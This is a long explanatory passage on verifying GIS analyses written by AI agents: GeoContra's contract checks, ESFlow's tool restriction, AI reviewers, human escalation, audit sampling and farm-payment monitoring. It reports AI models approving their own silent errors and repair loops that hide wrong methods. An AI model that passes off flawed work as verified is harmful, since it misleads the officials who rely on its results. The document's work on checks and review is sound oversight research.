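Xiao and colleagues built GeoContra to apply such rules to GIS scripts that language models write. Each task has a contract, a file that lists what the analysis requires in a form that software can check. It describes the question, the input files with their columns and CRS, the expected output, the operations the script should use and the shortcuts it must avoid. For a count of the bus stops near each school, the contract requires a CRS suitable for measuring distance, one output row per school and no negative counts. For walking times to a hospital, it requires a search for the shortest path through the streets and forbids straight-line distance.

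The model writes a script, and GeoContra then works through four steps:

1. The static check reads the script without running it. It looks for distances measured before a conversion to a suitable CRS, columns that do not exist in the data, spatial relations written the wrong way round (such as polygons inside points) and forbidden methods.
2. The runtime check runs the script and opens the output file. It tests whether the file has the required columns and the right number of rows, whether any identifier appears twice, and whether the values are possible.
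3. The task check looks for the operation that the task needs, such as a buffer for a count of nearby places.
4. If any check fails, GeoContra sends the script back to the model with a list of the violations and suggested fixes. The model writes a new version and the checks start again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

A script passes only if it runs and the checks find no violations at all.

In one task, a model working without GeoContra calculated travel times to hospitals in Watertown, Massachusetts. Its script ran normally, but some of the times were negative. In another task, a model had to find footpaths that cross the land around water in Somerville. Its script produced a file without testing which paths crossed that land. The task check found the omission, and one repair fixed it.

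### What the reported gains measure

Xiao and colleagues tested GeoContra on 7,079 tasks with map data from 15 areas of Greater Boston. Each model did every task once alone and once with GeoContra.

| | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Script ran, model alone | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Script ran, with GeoContra | 98.2% | 97.6% |
| Passed every check, model alone | 47.6% | 57.7% |
| Passed every check, with GeoContra | 77.5% | 81.5% |

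When DeepSeek-V4 worked alone, 43% of its scripts ran but broke at least one rule. Eleven open models also improved, from an average of 18.3% to 44.9% on a smaller set of 300 tasks. Tasks that counted places within a buffer were 42% of the total but produced about two thirds of DeepSeek-V4's overall gain. Tasks about faulty or overlapping shapes were the main group that did not improve.

Xiao and colleagues call the pass rate "spatial correctness", but it measures whether scripts obey the rules, not whether their answers are right. They use the same checks to identify what the model must repair and to score the final script. The comparison is also uneven, because GeoContra gives the model the constraints and the expected and forbidden methods before it starts. A model working alone receives only the request, the file descriptions and the required output, so it can fail for breaking a rule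 it was never given. In the Watertown task, GeoContra's first script passed without repairs, which suggests that the extra instructions solved the problem. Running the model with the rules but without repairs would show how much each part contributes.

Some of the improvement is certainly real, since a negative travel time is wrong whatever the request meant. To find out how much is real, someone would have to solve the tasks independently and compare the answers. This would reveal scripts that pass every check but give a wrong result. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a script can contain the right operation, produce an implausible pattern on the map and still pass. The comparison would also reveal false alarms, since the static check accepts only coordinate conversion methods it recognises and might reject a correct script that uses an unusual one.

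No published study seems to have measured how often GIS scripts pass a contract despite giving a wrong answer. For ordinary programming, *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used software that proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification, a much stricter test than GeoContra's. On two sets of exercises, 11% and 15% of the proved programs still failed tests that the model had not seen. The share could well be higher for GIS scripts, since GeoContra's task check mainly tests whether a script uses the right kind of operation. In tests by Pothuri and colleagues, using the right kind of operation was seldom enough to get a correct result.

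### Restricting the agent to tested tools

Another approach is to stop the agent from writing analysis code. *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026) describes ESFlow, a system for studying rivers and land surfaces in the output of a climate model. The agent chooses from 24 tools that experts maintain and lists which to run, in what order and with what settings. Ordinary software checks the list against the catalogue of tools, then runs the tools listed. Unit conversion, averaging over time and weighting by area happen inside the tools, where the agent cannot change them.

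Zhou and colleagues had six language models do each of seven tasks four times with ESFlow and four times with freely written Python code. If a run crashed, the model received the error message and could try up to three times to fix its work. A result counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched those of a reference analysis that a person had built and inspected.

| Result | ESFlow | ESFlow after repairs | Free code | Free code after repairs |
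|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 85% | 5% | 9% |
| Silent error | 5% | 5% | 16% | 39% |
| Obviously wrong | 0% | 2% | 13% | 22% |
| Crashed | 14% | 8% | 66% | 30% |

Repairs made free code more dangerous because they turned 61 crashes into finished analyses, of which only six were correct and 39 contained silent errors. After the repairs, fewer than one in five of the free-code results that looked plausible were correct, compared with 95% for ESFlow. An error message describes why the script stopped, so the model fixes that and may leave a wrong method in place. GeoContra's repair loop should be safer because it also reports broken rules, but it cannot report an error that no rule covers.

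The 5% success rate probably makes free code look worse than it is. One script by GPT-5 came within 1–2% of the reference averages but counted as a silent error because it ignored the share of sea in coastal grid cells. That was a mistake, though some users could tolerate its effect. In the public review of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, an anonymous referee asked whether the free code could call the same tested tools as ESFlow. If it could not, part of ESFlow's advantage comes from reusing good code. The referee also asked how the researchers had validated the tools. If the reference analyses used the same tools, a fault in one of them would affect both ESFlow's results and the reference, and the comparison would not reveal it.

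ESFlow also allows the agent to choose wrong settings. All eight of its silent errors came from one model, o4-mini, which often read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five, so the tool ran correctly on the wrong data.

This reliability comes with less flexibility. ESFlow cannot do an analysis for which it has no tool, and its workflows cannot include conditions such as "if no parcel qualifies, extend the limit to 500 m". Zhou and colleagues warn that some models will still assemble an answer from the tools they have. A clinic agent with a buffer tool but no street-routing tool might therefore answer a question about walking distance by drawing a circle.

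Adding a tool to ESFlow takes a Python function and 10 to 15 lines of description, but someone also has to test it and keep it up to date. If a data supplier renames a column or changes its units, an old tool may keep running and produce silent errors. This work makes sense for a ranking that a city repeats every year, but free code with a contract may be more practical for a question asked only once.

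### A contract for the clinic ranking

A short contract for the 40 parcels could contain these rules:

1. Each of the 40 parcel numbers appears exactly once in the result, with either a rank or a reason for exclusion.
2. The clinic layer has 11 records, the same number as the health department's register, and the geocoder matched each address to a building.
3. Every layer is in the national grid before the script measures distances or areas.
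4. The edge of each bus-stop buffer is between 390 and 410 m from the stop, according to a separate formula that uses latitude and longitude.
5. Every outline is valid, and repairs change no parcel's area by more than 1%.
6. No distance is negative or greater than 30 km, and the neighbourhood populations add up to the city's total.
7. The script tests every parcel against the flood zone and measures distances to clinics along streets, never in a straight line.
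8. The analysis stops if the bus-stop test keeps every parcel or none.

A script that draws 400-degree buffers fails the check because its layer is not in the national grid. A layer in Web Mercator fails for the same reason, and the separate formula would show that the buffer's edge is only 246 m from the stop. The formula would also catch a layer in degrees that someone had wrongly labelled as the national grid.

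A lost parcel is just as easy to detect. Suppose the original file lists 40 parcels, but the result ranks 22 and gives reasons for excluding 17, for a total of 39. The software compares the parcel numbers in the two lists and finds that parcel 31 is missing. A row count alone isn't enough, because a faulty join could drop one parcel and list another twice, leaving the total at 40.

But an old flood map would pass every rule. It can have the right coordinate reference system, valid outlines and plausible values and still leave out land that now floods. The city could set a maximum age for each layer, but a recent map can also be wrong. A clinic in the wrong place would pass too if the geocoder matched its address to a real building on another street.

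The contract also cannot check whether the city chose the right goal. Suppose care for young children is in shortest supply, but the official asks the agent to count residents of all ages. The agent can follow the request, pass every check and still put the clinic in a district with few children.

A contract can also be too weak to catch many errors. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 will pass. *Multi-agent autonomous GeoAI framework for scalable and self-improving geospatial intelligence* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared its own GIS system with several simpler ones. All of them met the study's contract, so the contract could not show which was most accurate. A city can test its contract by deliberately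 introducing an error into a correct analysis, such as deleting a parcel or changing the CRS, and seeing whether a check fails.

Xiao and colleagues generated their requests and contracts from the same templates, so each contract fitted its request, but a real official's request comes without a contract. If the clinic agent writes both the contract and the script, and takes "within 400 m" to mean straight-line distance when the official meant walking distance, the script will pass a check for the wrong distance. A person should therefore approve the contract before the analysis runs, since reading its eight rules takes much less time than reading the code.

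### Asking a second AI system to review the analysis

An AI reviewer can look for errors that nobody wrote a rule for. But it may share the first system's mistake, because language models are trained on much of the same text and tend to develop the same habits. Both may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way. When one ESFlow task asked for summary statistics of river flow, five of the six models averaged the daily flows into monthly ones before calculating the extremes, which smooths out the highest and lowest days. A reviewer with the same habit would not notice the problem.

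Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. So better models may make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make are more likely to be shared.

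Models can also approve their own mistakes. *Articulate but Wrong* (Reddy, Lolla and Sanku, 2026) tested 11 models on converting short programs from an old version of Python to a new one and then judging whether the converted programs still behaved the same way. On the programs most likely to change behaviour, the models approved 32% of their own silent errors. The share ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for one. That model correctly explained that the two versions divide whole numbers differently, but still judged that its program, which divided whole numbers, would behave as before.

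A more thorough AI review catches more errors but still misses many. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 software changes written by AI agents, 55 of them faulty. The strongest model accepted 67% of the faulty changes at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort, and no other setting did better. The true failure rate may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 changes it is debatable whether the original request required what the failed test checked.

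Using a different model as the reviewer gives some protection. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that wrote the programs and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so a better reviewer may matter as much as a different one. But the five models in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) mostly found the same bugs, and in 19 of 150 code samples none of them found anything.

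Fixed checks and AI reviewers seem to work best together, because they miss different errors. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted errors in small scientific reports. Fixed checks compared each number in a report with the results file and the log of the run. They caught all 49 reports where the three sources disagreed, but none of the 25 where the same wrong number appeared in all three. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. If the clinic agent writes the same wrong distance in its map, table and summary, a consistency check will pass it, but a reviewer that recalculates the distance could find the error.

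Dong also planted faults in 140 data tables and compared fixed rules with the AI reviewer.

| | Faulty tables flagged | Intact tables flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| AI reviewer | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Both together | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The AI reviewer was good at detecting values that made no sense together, such as an average in the wrong unit. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which one column was out of order. Another model, which had written the code in Dong's other tests, flagged 67 of the 140 intact tables. For at least 48 of those 67, its output misstated a fact about the file, such as the number of rows.

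*Agentic AI for Remote Sensing* (2026) likewise argues that an AI system that checks satellite analyses needs fixed tests of alignment, units and dates, because a language model reviewing its own work mainly tests whether the reasoning is consistent. In Dong's experiment, the fixed rules and the AI reviewer together still missed 28 of the 140 faulty tables, and each table had only about 120 rows.

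## Choosing what to review and checking it

Automatic checks leave some errors for people to find, and few organisations have enough staff to examine every case. Suppose the imaginary city also uses its agent to decide which of 10,000 homes qualify for a flood-protection grant, and the agent gets 200 of them wrong. Staff have time to review 500 cases, and they catch 70% of the errors in the cases they review. If they choose the 500 at random, about 10 will contain an error, and staff will catch about 7 of these.

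Reviewers will catch more errors if software flags the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 1,000 homes, and 120 of the 200 errors are among them. A random 500 of the flagged cases will contain about 60 errors, and reviewers will catch 42. That is six times as many for the same work, although 158 errors remain.

### Rules for escalation

Escalation means sending a case from automatic handling to a person, or from one reviewer to a more senior one. The city could use escalation rules for the grants.

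| Reason to escalate | Example rule | Errors the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, or harm that is hard to undo | The agent refuses a home with a basement flat | Small losses spread over many homes |
| Closeness to a limit | The home is within 60 m of the flood line | Addresses placed in the wrong town |
| Old data | An observation is older than its layer's maximum age | Recent records that are wrong |
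| Model uncertainty | The home is unlike any in the training data | Confident mistakes about ordinary homes |
| Disagreement between methods | Two flood models give different answers | Mistakes that both models share |

Canada's federal government uses harm and reversibility to grade whole systems. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the effects of automated decisions as reversible and brief at the lowest level, and irreversible and perpetual at the highest. The current version still considers duration and reversibility, along with other factors. By this standard, the choice of a clinic site should always get a full review, because the building will stand for decades.

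For the grants, staff could multiply each home's chance of an error by the harm the error would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has wrongly awarded one home a €500 grant, and a 2% chance that it has wrongly refused another home, which would then suffer €40,000 of flood damage. The expected losses are €100 and €800, so staff should review the refusal first, even though it is a tenth as likely to be wrong. An appeal reduces the harm only if the household notices the mistake and the city corrects it before the flood. Money is a poor measure of danger to life, so the city could have a person review every case that involves such danger.

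The 60 m rule comes from the earlier table for points near a boundary, where the chance of placing a point on the wrong side falls to about 2% at that distance. Maps made from satellite images also tend to have more errors near boundaries. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), an international protocol for testing such maps, gives an example from Nepal in which people checked 100 random points in each of six zones for forest loss. They found it at 5 of the 100 points just outside the areas where the map showed forest loss or gain, and at none of the 100 points deep inside stable forest. The numbers are small, but they fit the protocol's general advice to sample the edges of mapped areas separately.

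Cases near a limit are also harder for the reviewer. If a map counts land as forest when tree cover exceeds 70%, people looking at an image will struggle to classify a plot with 69% cover. For a home close to the flood line, a surveyed position may therefore be more useful than a second reviewer's opinion.

A language model's stated confidence is a poor flag, because it barely separated right answers from wrong ones on local questions. The dissimilarity index, which measures how far a place is from the training data, is probably a better one. The city can test any flag by comparing the error rates of flagged and unflagged cases. The flag is useless if the two rates are about equal. In the grant example, 12% of flagged cases are wrong, compared with 0.9% of the others (80 out of 9,000).

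Having a person review each home on which two flood models disagree makes sense, but flood models disagree so often that this rule could flag a large share of the 10,000 homes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

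### A random sample of cases without a flag

In the grant example, 80 errors have no flag. Staff who review only flagged cases will miss them and cannot tell how many there are. If the city then uses the errors staff have found to improve its flags, the flags will get better at finding those kinds of error but not others.

Suppose staff review 400 flagged cases and 100 random cases from the other 9,000. They will catch about 34 errors in total instead of 42, but the random sample can warn them if the flags are missing many errors. The sample would contain about one error if there were 80 unflagged errors and about nine if there were 800, in which case staff would almost certainly catch at least one. But the sample could not reliably distinguish 80 unflagged errors from 160. The city could combine samples from several months if the agent and its data have not changed in the meantime.

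The sample should include both refusals and awards, as EDPS recommends for any sample of automated decisions. Households the agent wrongly refuses may appeal, but few people appeal against a grant they should not have received. Staff should also get the random cases unlabelled and mixed in with the flagged ones, because they may look less carefully at a case they expect to be right.

The 70% catch rate needs testing too. EDPS suggests regularly planting errors, as long as this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond. If staff find 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. People who catch every mistyped house number may still miss an outdated flood map, so a test with only typing errors would overstate their catch rate. Someone must also remove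 each planted error before the city sends out its letters.

### The rule of three

An audit measures how often finished decisions are wrong. If an auditor checks *n* random decisions and finds no errors, the error rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* decisions are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

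(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, an auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That would still allow up to about 100 errors in 10,000 decisions.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a side effect does not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. Auditors similarly need to ask how many errors their review would catch. If they catch only 70% of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 apparently clean cases is 3/(0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%.

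The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If only 20 of the 300 homes are rural, the limit for rural homes is about 14%, even if reviewers find no errors in the whole sample.

Tyukavina and colleagues use another method and get smaller upper limits on the error rate: 2.3% for 100 cases with no errors, 4.5% for 50 and 10.9% for 20. The rule of three seems safer, because if the true error rate were 2.3%, 100 random cases would all be right about 10% of the time, twice as often as 95% confidence allows.

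EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, but a fixed percentage is a poor guide. Tyukavina and colleagues explain that precision depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on their share of the total. Ten percent of 200 decisions is only 20 cases, while 10% of 100,000 is 10,000 cases, far more than most audits need. When an auditor expects to find some errors, the number to check is:

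*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the expected error rate and *d* is the acceptable margin at 95% confidence. The auditor needs about 750 cases to measure an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point.

### Stratified random samples

All these formulas require the auditor to choose cases at random. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) explains how to test maps of changes such as deforestation. It recommends a quick look at the map first, because there is no point in measuring the accuracy of an obviously unusable one. Its most important rule for measuring accuracy is to use a probability sample, which gives every place a known chance of selection above zero. An auditor who picks homes along main roads or files with complete paperwork breaks this rule, and the result is weak evidence about the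 other homes.

Sometimes an auditor cannot check a selected case, for instance because nobody will open the gate. Olofsson and colleagues would have the auditor report the number of such cases. Replacing them with neighboring houses would leave out hard-to-reach places, where the city's data may also be worse.

A simple random sample may contain very few cases of a rare kind, so an auditor can use a stratified random sample instead. The auditor divides the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Tyukavina and colleagues suggest at least 50 cases per stratum. The auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each stratum.

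| Stratum | Decisions | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 400 | 4 | 1% |

Dividing 16 errors by 500 cases gives 3.2%, which is too high because flagged homes make up a fifth of the sample but only a tenth of the decisions. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the decisions gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%, give or take about 1.1 percentage points.

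A stratum where early checks find nothing still needs a sample. In the Nepal example, a standard formula divided the next round of checks according to how much forest loss the first round had found in each stratum. It assigned no checks to the core of the stable forest, about 18% of the country, because the first 100 points there showed no loss. Tyukavina and colleagues replaced the observed loss rate of zero with a tiny assumed rate, which gave this stratum 22 checks.

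### Audits of neighbouring cases

Auditors may visit ten homes on one street to save travel, but those ten usually provide less information than ten from all over the city. If the geocoder has misplaced a whole housing estate, the second home there only repeats what the auditor learned from the first. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction for studies of animals in herds, and it works for homes in streets too:

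design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of cases per cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

Suppose the auditor checks 300 homes, ten in each of 30 streets, and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 300 homes give as much information as about 107 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 2.8%, rather than the 1% it would give for 300 independent homes. If *ρ* were 1, the audit would give only as much information as 30 homes, one for each street.

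The correction applies when the auditor selects homes in groups. Two homes in a simple random sample may be neighbours, and Tyukavina and colleagues warn against moving or dropping one to spread the sample out. Doing so would change each home's chance of selection in a way that is hard to calculate.

### Errors in the auditor's own answers

The auditor can also be wrong. Olofsson and colleagues require the evidence used for checking to be considerably more accurate than the map. The 2025 protocol, which Olofsson helped write, covers in more detail how often that evidence falls short, citing a study in which experts disagreed about roughly 30% of the cases they classified from images.

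Mistakes in checking matter most when errors are rare. Suppose auditors check all 10,000 grant decisions, catch 70% of the 200 errors, and wrongly reject 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. They will report 140 real errors and 98 false ones. Their estimate of the error rate, 2.4%, is close to the true rate of 2%, but 41% of the decisions they call wrong are right.

A larger sample does not make up for inaccurate checks. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison in which 100 checks that were 99% accurate gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 checks that were 95% accurate. So an auditor with a week may do better to visit a few homes than to glance at images of thousands. The protocol recommends reserving at least 30% of a mapping project's budget for testing accuracy.

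### Reviewing the clinic ranking

For the clinic ranking, the reviewer has one analysis and more time to check it. The agent has ranked 22 of the 40 parcels and recommends parcel 12.

Before opening the map, the reviewer writes down the question in plain words: which available parcel, outside the flood zone and within a 400 m walk of a bus stop, would bring care closer to the most people who now live more than 2 km from a clinic? The reviewer asks the official to confirm the question, then checks the code against it. This shows whether the analysis answers the wrong question, for example by measuring the 400 m in a straight line or counting residents who already live near a clinic.

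Next, the reviewer lists every file the agent used, with its owner, its CRS and the date when someone last observed the places in it. This list can expose outdated records and wrong files, such as a draft of the flood map that the city later corrected. The land-use register still relies on the photograph from June 2022, so the reviewer looks up recent building permits for the top parcels.

The reviewer then traces the analysis step by step, using the log of what the agent ran rather than the agent's summary. Omitted steps don't appear in the log, so it helps to list the necessary steps first and tick them off. The reviewer also opens the file each step produced, which exposes steps run in the wrong order and wrong settings, such as a 400-foot buffer.

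At each step, the reviewer counts the records.

| Step | Before | After | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert bus stops to the national grid | 612 stops | 587 stops | None |
| Remove parcels in the flood zone | 40 parcels | 31 parcels | 9 overlap the zone |
| Keep parcels near a bus stop | 31 parcels | 22 parcels | 9 are too far away |

The parcel counts add up, but 25 bus stops went missing when the coordinates were converted, a step that should never change the number of stops. Some of the nine parcels labeled "too far away" may be close to one of the missing stops. Counting records exposes losses like this, as well as duplicates.

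Reviewers can find misplaced points and values attached to the wrong record by testing places they know. For example, the distance to the nearest clinic should be 0 m at an existing clinic, and a parcel that flooded last winter should be in the flood zone. Reviewers should also test a few unfamiliar places chosen at random.

The reviewer then recomputes at least one result from the original data with different software, and writes down the answer before looking at the agent's, to reduce the risk of automation bias. One parcel from the list and one that the agent rejected make a good pair, since some errors only remove parcels. If the two figures differ, their ratio may reveal the cause:

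- about 3.28 suggests that one figure is in feet and the other in metres
- about 1.62 suggests Web Mercator coordinates, which stretch distances by this factor at latitude 52°
- anything from 1 to 1.41 could be the difference between a straight line and a route along a regular grid of streets

After that, the reviewer varies the assumptions, such as the bus-stop limit, the zones and the population file, to see whether the ranking depends on arbitrary choices. The reviewer can also work out how large an error would change the winner. If parcel 12 would serve 1,840 distant residents and parcel 27 would serve 1,790, an error of less than 3% in the population counts could reverse their order. The city should then treat the two as tied and choose on other grounds.

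Finally, the reviewer visits the top sites, ideally with a nurse or a patient who uses a walking frame. A visit can reveal a new building, a missing pavement or a slope too steep for a wheelchair. It can also correct mistaken ideas about who uses a place. In *Fast Four*, an interview on Esri's website, Chiappinelli and Katz describe a furniture company whose data showed its typical customer as a white woman of about 35 with an average to middle income. People who asked questions and looked at the cars in the car park concluded that another key group was Hispanic, family-oriented and on lower incomes, with more men than women. Cars are weak evidence about their owners, but the visit gave the company a reason to question its data. The clinic reviewer should also visit one or two parcels that narrowly failed, because visiting only the top sites cannot reveal a good site that the agent wrongly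 rejected.

If the reviewer finds an error at any step, the agent has to rerun the analysis, and the reviewer has to repeat the counts and tests on the new version. For example, restoring the 25 bus stops could bring back several parcels that nobody has checked.

### The experts' review of GISAgentBench's reference solutions

Pothuri and colleagues reviewed their benchmark's reference solutions in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 wrote the solutions. Unlike the agents in the test, it could open the data directly and write its own Python code to work out the right answer, but it then had to produce that answer with the benchmark's 128 tools. Solutions that failed the automatic checks went through a repair stage, which could correct names, settings and the order of steps but not change the task. Only solutions that ran and produced a file in the required format went on to the experts.

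Three GIS experts, all co-authors, then traced the solutions by hand. Pothuri and colleagues list six kinds of fault that the automatic checks could not detect.

| Fault in a reference solution | Similar fault in the clinic analysis |
|---|---|
| A calculation used a column that no earlier step had produced, so the results were zeros or blanks | Every parcel serves 0 distant residents |
| Areas and distances were in degrees | A bus stop is "0.0036" away |
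| The software calculated slope from elevation data in degrees | A gentle hillside appears almost vertical |
| The file identified rows by a column that the request had not mentioned, or whose name had changed on export | The city's own software cannot find the parcel numbers |
| Rows matched one position off, or the software cut something short | Parcel 12 has the distance that belongs to parcel 13 |
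| The software measured shapes before it repaired their outlines | A parcel whose outline crosses itself has the wrong area |

The shifted rows would be especially hard to detect automatically. If every distance moves down one row and the last moves to the top, the number of rows, the total and the highest and lowest values all stay the same, so the result would pass the example contract for the clinic ranking. A reviewer would probably find the fault by looking up the distance for one known parcel.

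Pothuri and colleagues removed tasks from the benchmark when the experts found them ambiguous. A city deciding where to put a clinic cannot discard an ambiguous request, so its reviewer has to ask the official who made it what they meant.

The review is only weak evidence of how well hand-tracing works. Pothuri and colleagues do not say how many solutions had faults, so the review gives no error rate to compare with the catch rates in other studies. They rechecked some solutions in a separate audit, but the reviewers were judging their own benchmark, and a few faults may remain among the tasks that no model solved.

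### Two independent reviewers

For decisions with legal effects or a large impact on people, EDPS recommends that more than one person check the case independently. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of errors, and one objection is enough to stop a case, it is tempting to multiply:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Together they would miss only 9%. This is right only if one reviewer's misses have no connection with the other's. If *q* is the share that each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

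share missed by both = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors (*q* = 0.3) and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 9% of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises this joint miss rate to 19.5%. At a correlation of 1, the rate is 30% because the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose the 60 errors in the 500 flagged grant cases include 12 that come from a flood map with a false date. Neither reviewer can detect these 12. Each catches 42 of the other 48 errors, so each misses 18 of the 60, or 30%. Even if their misses among the 48 are independent, about 13 of the 60 errors, or 21%, get past both reviewers.

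The overlap between the reviewers' findings would not reveal the problem. If the reviewers caught errors independently, the total number of errors would be roughly the number the first caught times the number the second caught, divided by the number both caught. In this example, both catch about 37, so the estimate is 42 × 42/37, or about 48, which leaves out the 12 errors that neither could see.

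The two reviewers need to work separately and from different evidence so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. One could use the agent's files and the other a site visit or a new survey. The drive-by before the FBI's raid in Atlanta failed as a check because it relied on the same navigation device as the raid.

Reviewers also repeat some of the map's mistakes if they can see its label, so Tyukavina and colleagues recommend hiding it. They describe a simulation in which researchers created several maps with accuracies from 80% to 93%, then tested them against reference data that shared half of its errors with one of the maps. Each time, that map appeared to be the most accurate, even when it was up to 13 percentage points less accurate than another.

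A second reviewer also takes time away from other cases. If staff have time for 500 reviews and check every case twice, they can cover only 250 flagged homes, which contain about 30 errors. Even if the two reviewers worked fully independently, staff would catch about 27 of those errors, compared with 42 if one person checked each of 500 homes. Double review therefore makes most sense for the few decisions where one missed error would do great harm, such as the clinic site.

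Tyukavina and colleagues describe a common way to combine two reviewers' opinions. The reviewers first classify each case alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ until they agree. They can mark answers they are unsure of, but those cases should stay in the results, because dropping them would make the map look more accurate than it is. EDPS suggests that organisations also record how often their reviewers disagree before they talk. A sudden fall in that rate might mean that the cases have become easier, or that the second reviewer has started to copy the first.

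EDPS recommends a documented way to break the tie if the reviewers still disagree, with escalation to senior management where necessary. A reviewer who disagrees with a system that reports high confidence should be able to use the same process. But seniority alone will not settle a question of fact. If one reviewer thinks parcel 12 is vacant and the other thinks someone has built on it, their manager may need to send someone to the parcel rather than look at the same photograph from 2022.

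## How organisations and laws arrange human review

The city in the clinic example can design its own review, but several organisations already run human review on a large scale. The biggest system is the European Union's Area Monitoring System, which uses satellite images to check farmers' subsidy claims. France's tax authority searches aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools. Volunteers correct the roads and buildings that software proposes for humanitarian maps, and companies review software rankings of sites for shops and warehouses.

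| | Farm payments | French pools | Humanitarian maps | Company sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Judges every parcel | Finds pools and compares them with tax records | Proposes roads and buildings | Scores and ranks sites |
| What reaches a person | Unclear parcels that affect a payment, and a yearly sample | Every mismatch | Every proposal a volunteer considers | Usually a shortlist |
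| Evidence that person has | Images, farmers' photos, sometimes a visit | The photograph, tax records, the owner's answers | Mostly the same image | Visits and local managers |
| Who can overrule the software | The paying agency | A tax officer | The volunteer, then a validator | Managers |
| How affected people can object | Change the claim or send evidence | Answer the tax office | Edit the map | Often no set route |
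| Published error rate | No EU-wide figure for wrong decisions | Over 60% of detections are false | No general figure | None |

### Satellite checks on European farm payments

The EU spends about €55 billion a year on its Common Agricultural Policy, and about 6.5 million farmers claim payments from it. In *Monitoring of Agricultural land in practice, concepts, solution, and relevance for LULUCF*, Loudjani (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes how checks on these claims have changed. Inspectors used to check a 5% sample, with a few images and a field visit. Software now follows every parcel all year, using free images from the EU's Sentinel satellites.

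A farmer first marks each parcel on a digital map and declares its use, such as growing wheat. The software then looks for the events that should follow. Wheat should turn green, ripen and disappear at harvest. A common measure of greenness is the vegetation index NDVI, which compares the near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A field that reflects 45% of near-infrared and 5% of red light has an index of 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% has an index of 0.2. A drop from 0.8 to 0.2 in early July would fit a wheat harvest, while a field that stays green until September probably holds something else.

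Each parcel is rated green if the images confirm the declaration, yellow if they are inconclusive, and red if they contradict it. In one of Loudjani's examples, 20 of 1,900 parcels were yellow and two were red. Staff follow up a yellow parcel only if it could change a payment.

The follow-up uses other evidence. In Ireland, an inspector may visit the parcel, or the farmer may be asked for geotagged photos, which record where and when they were taken (Irish Farmers Journal's *What is the eye in the sky doing in 2025*). The area monitoring system became mandatory across the EU in January 2023. Ireland started with four payment schemes and extended it to all area-based schemes from 2024 (Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021)).

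### How farmers can respond

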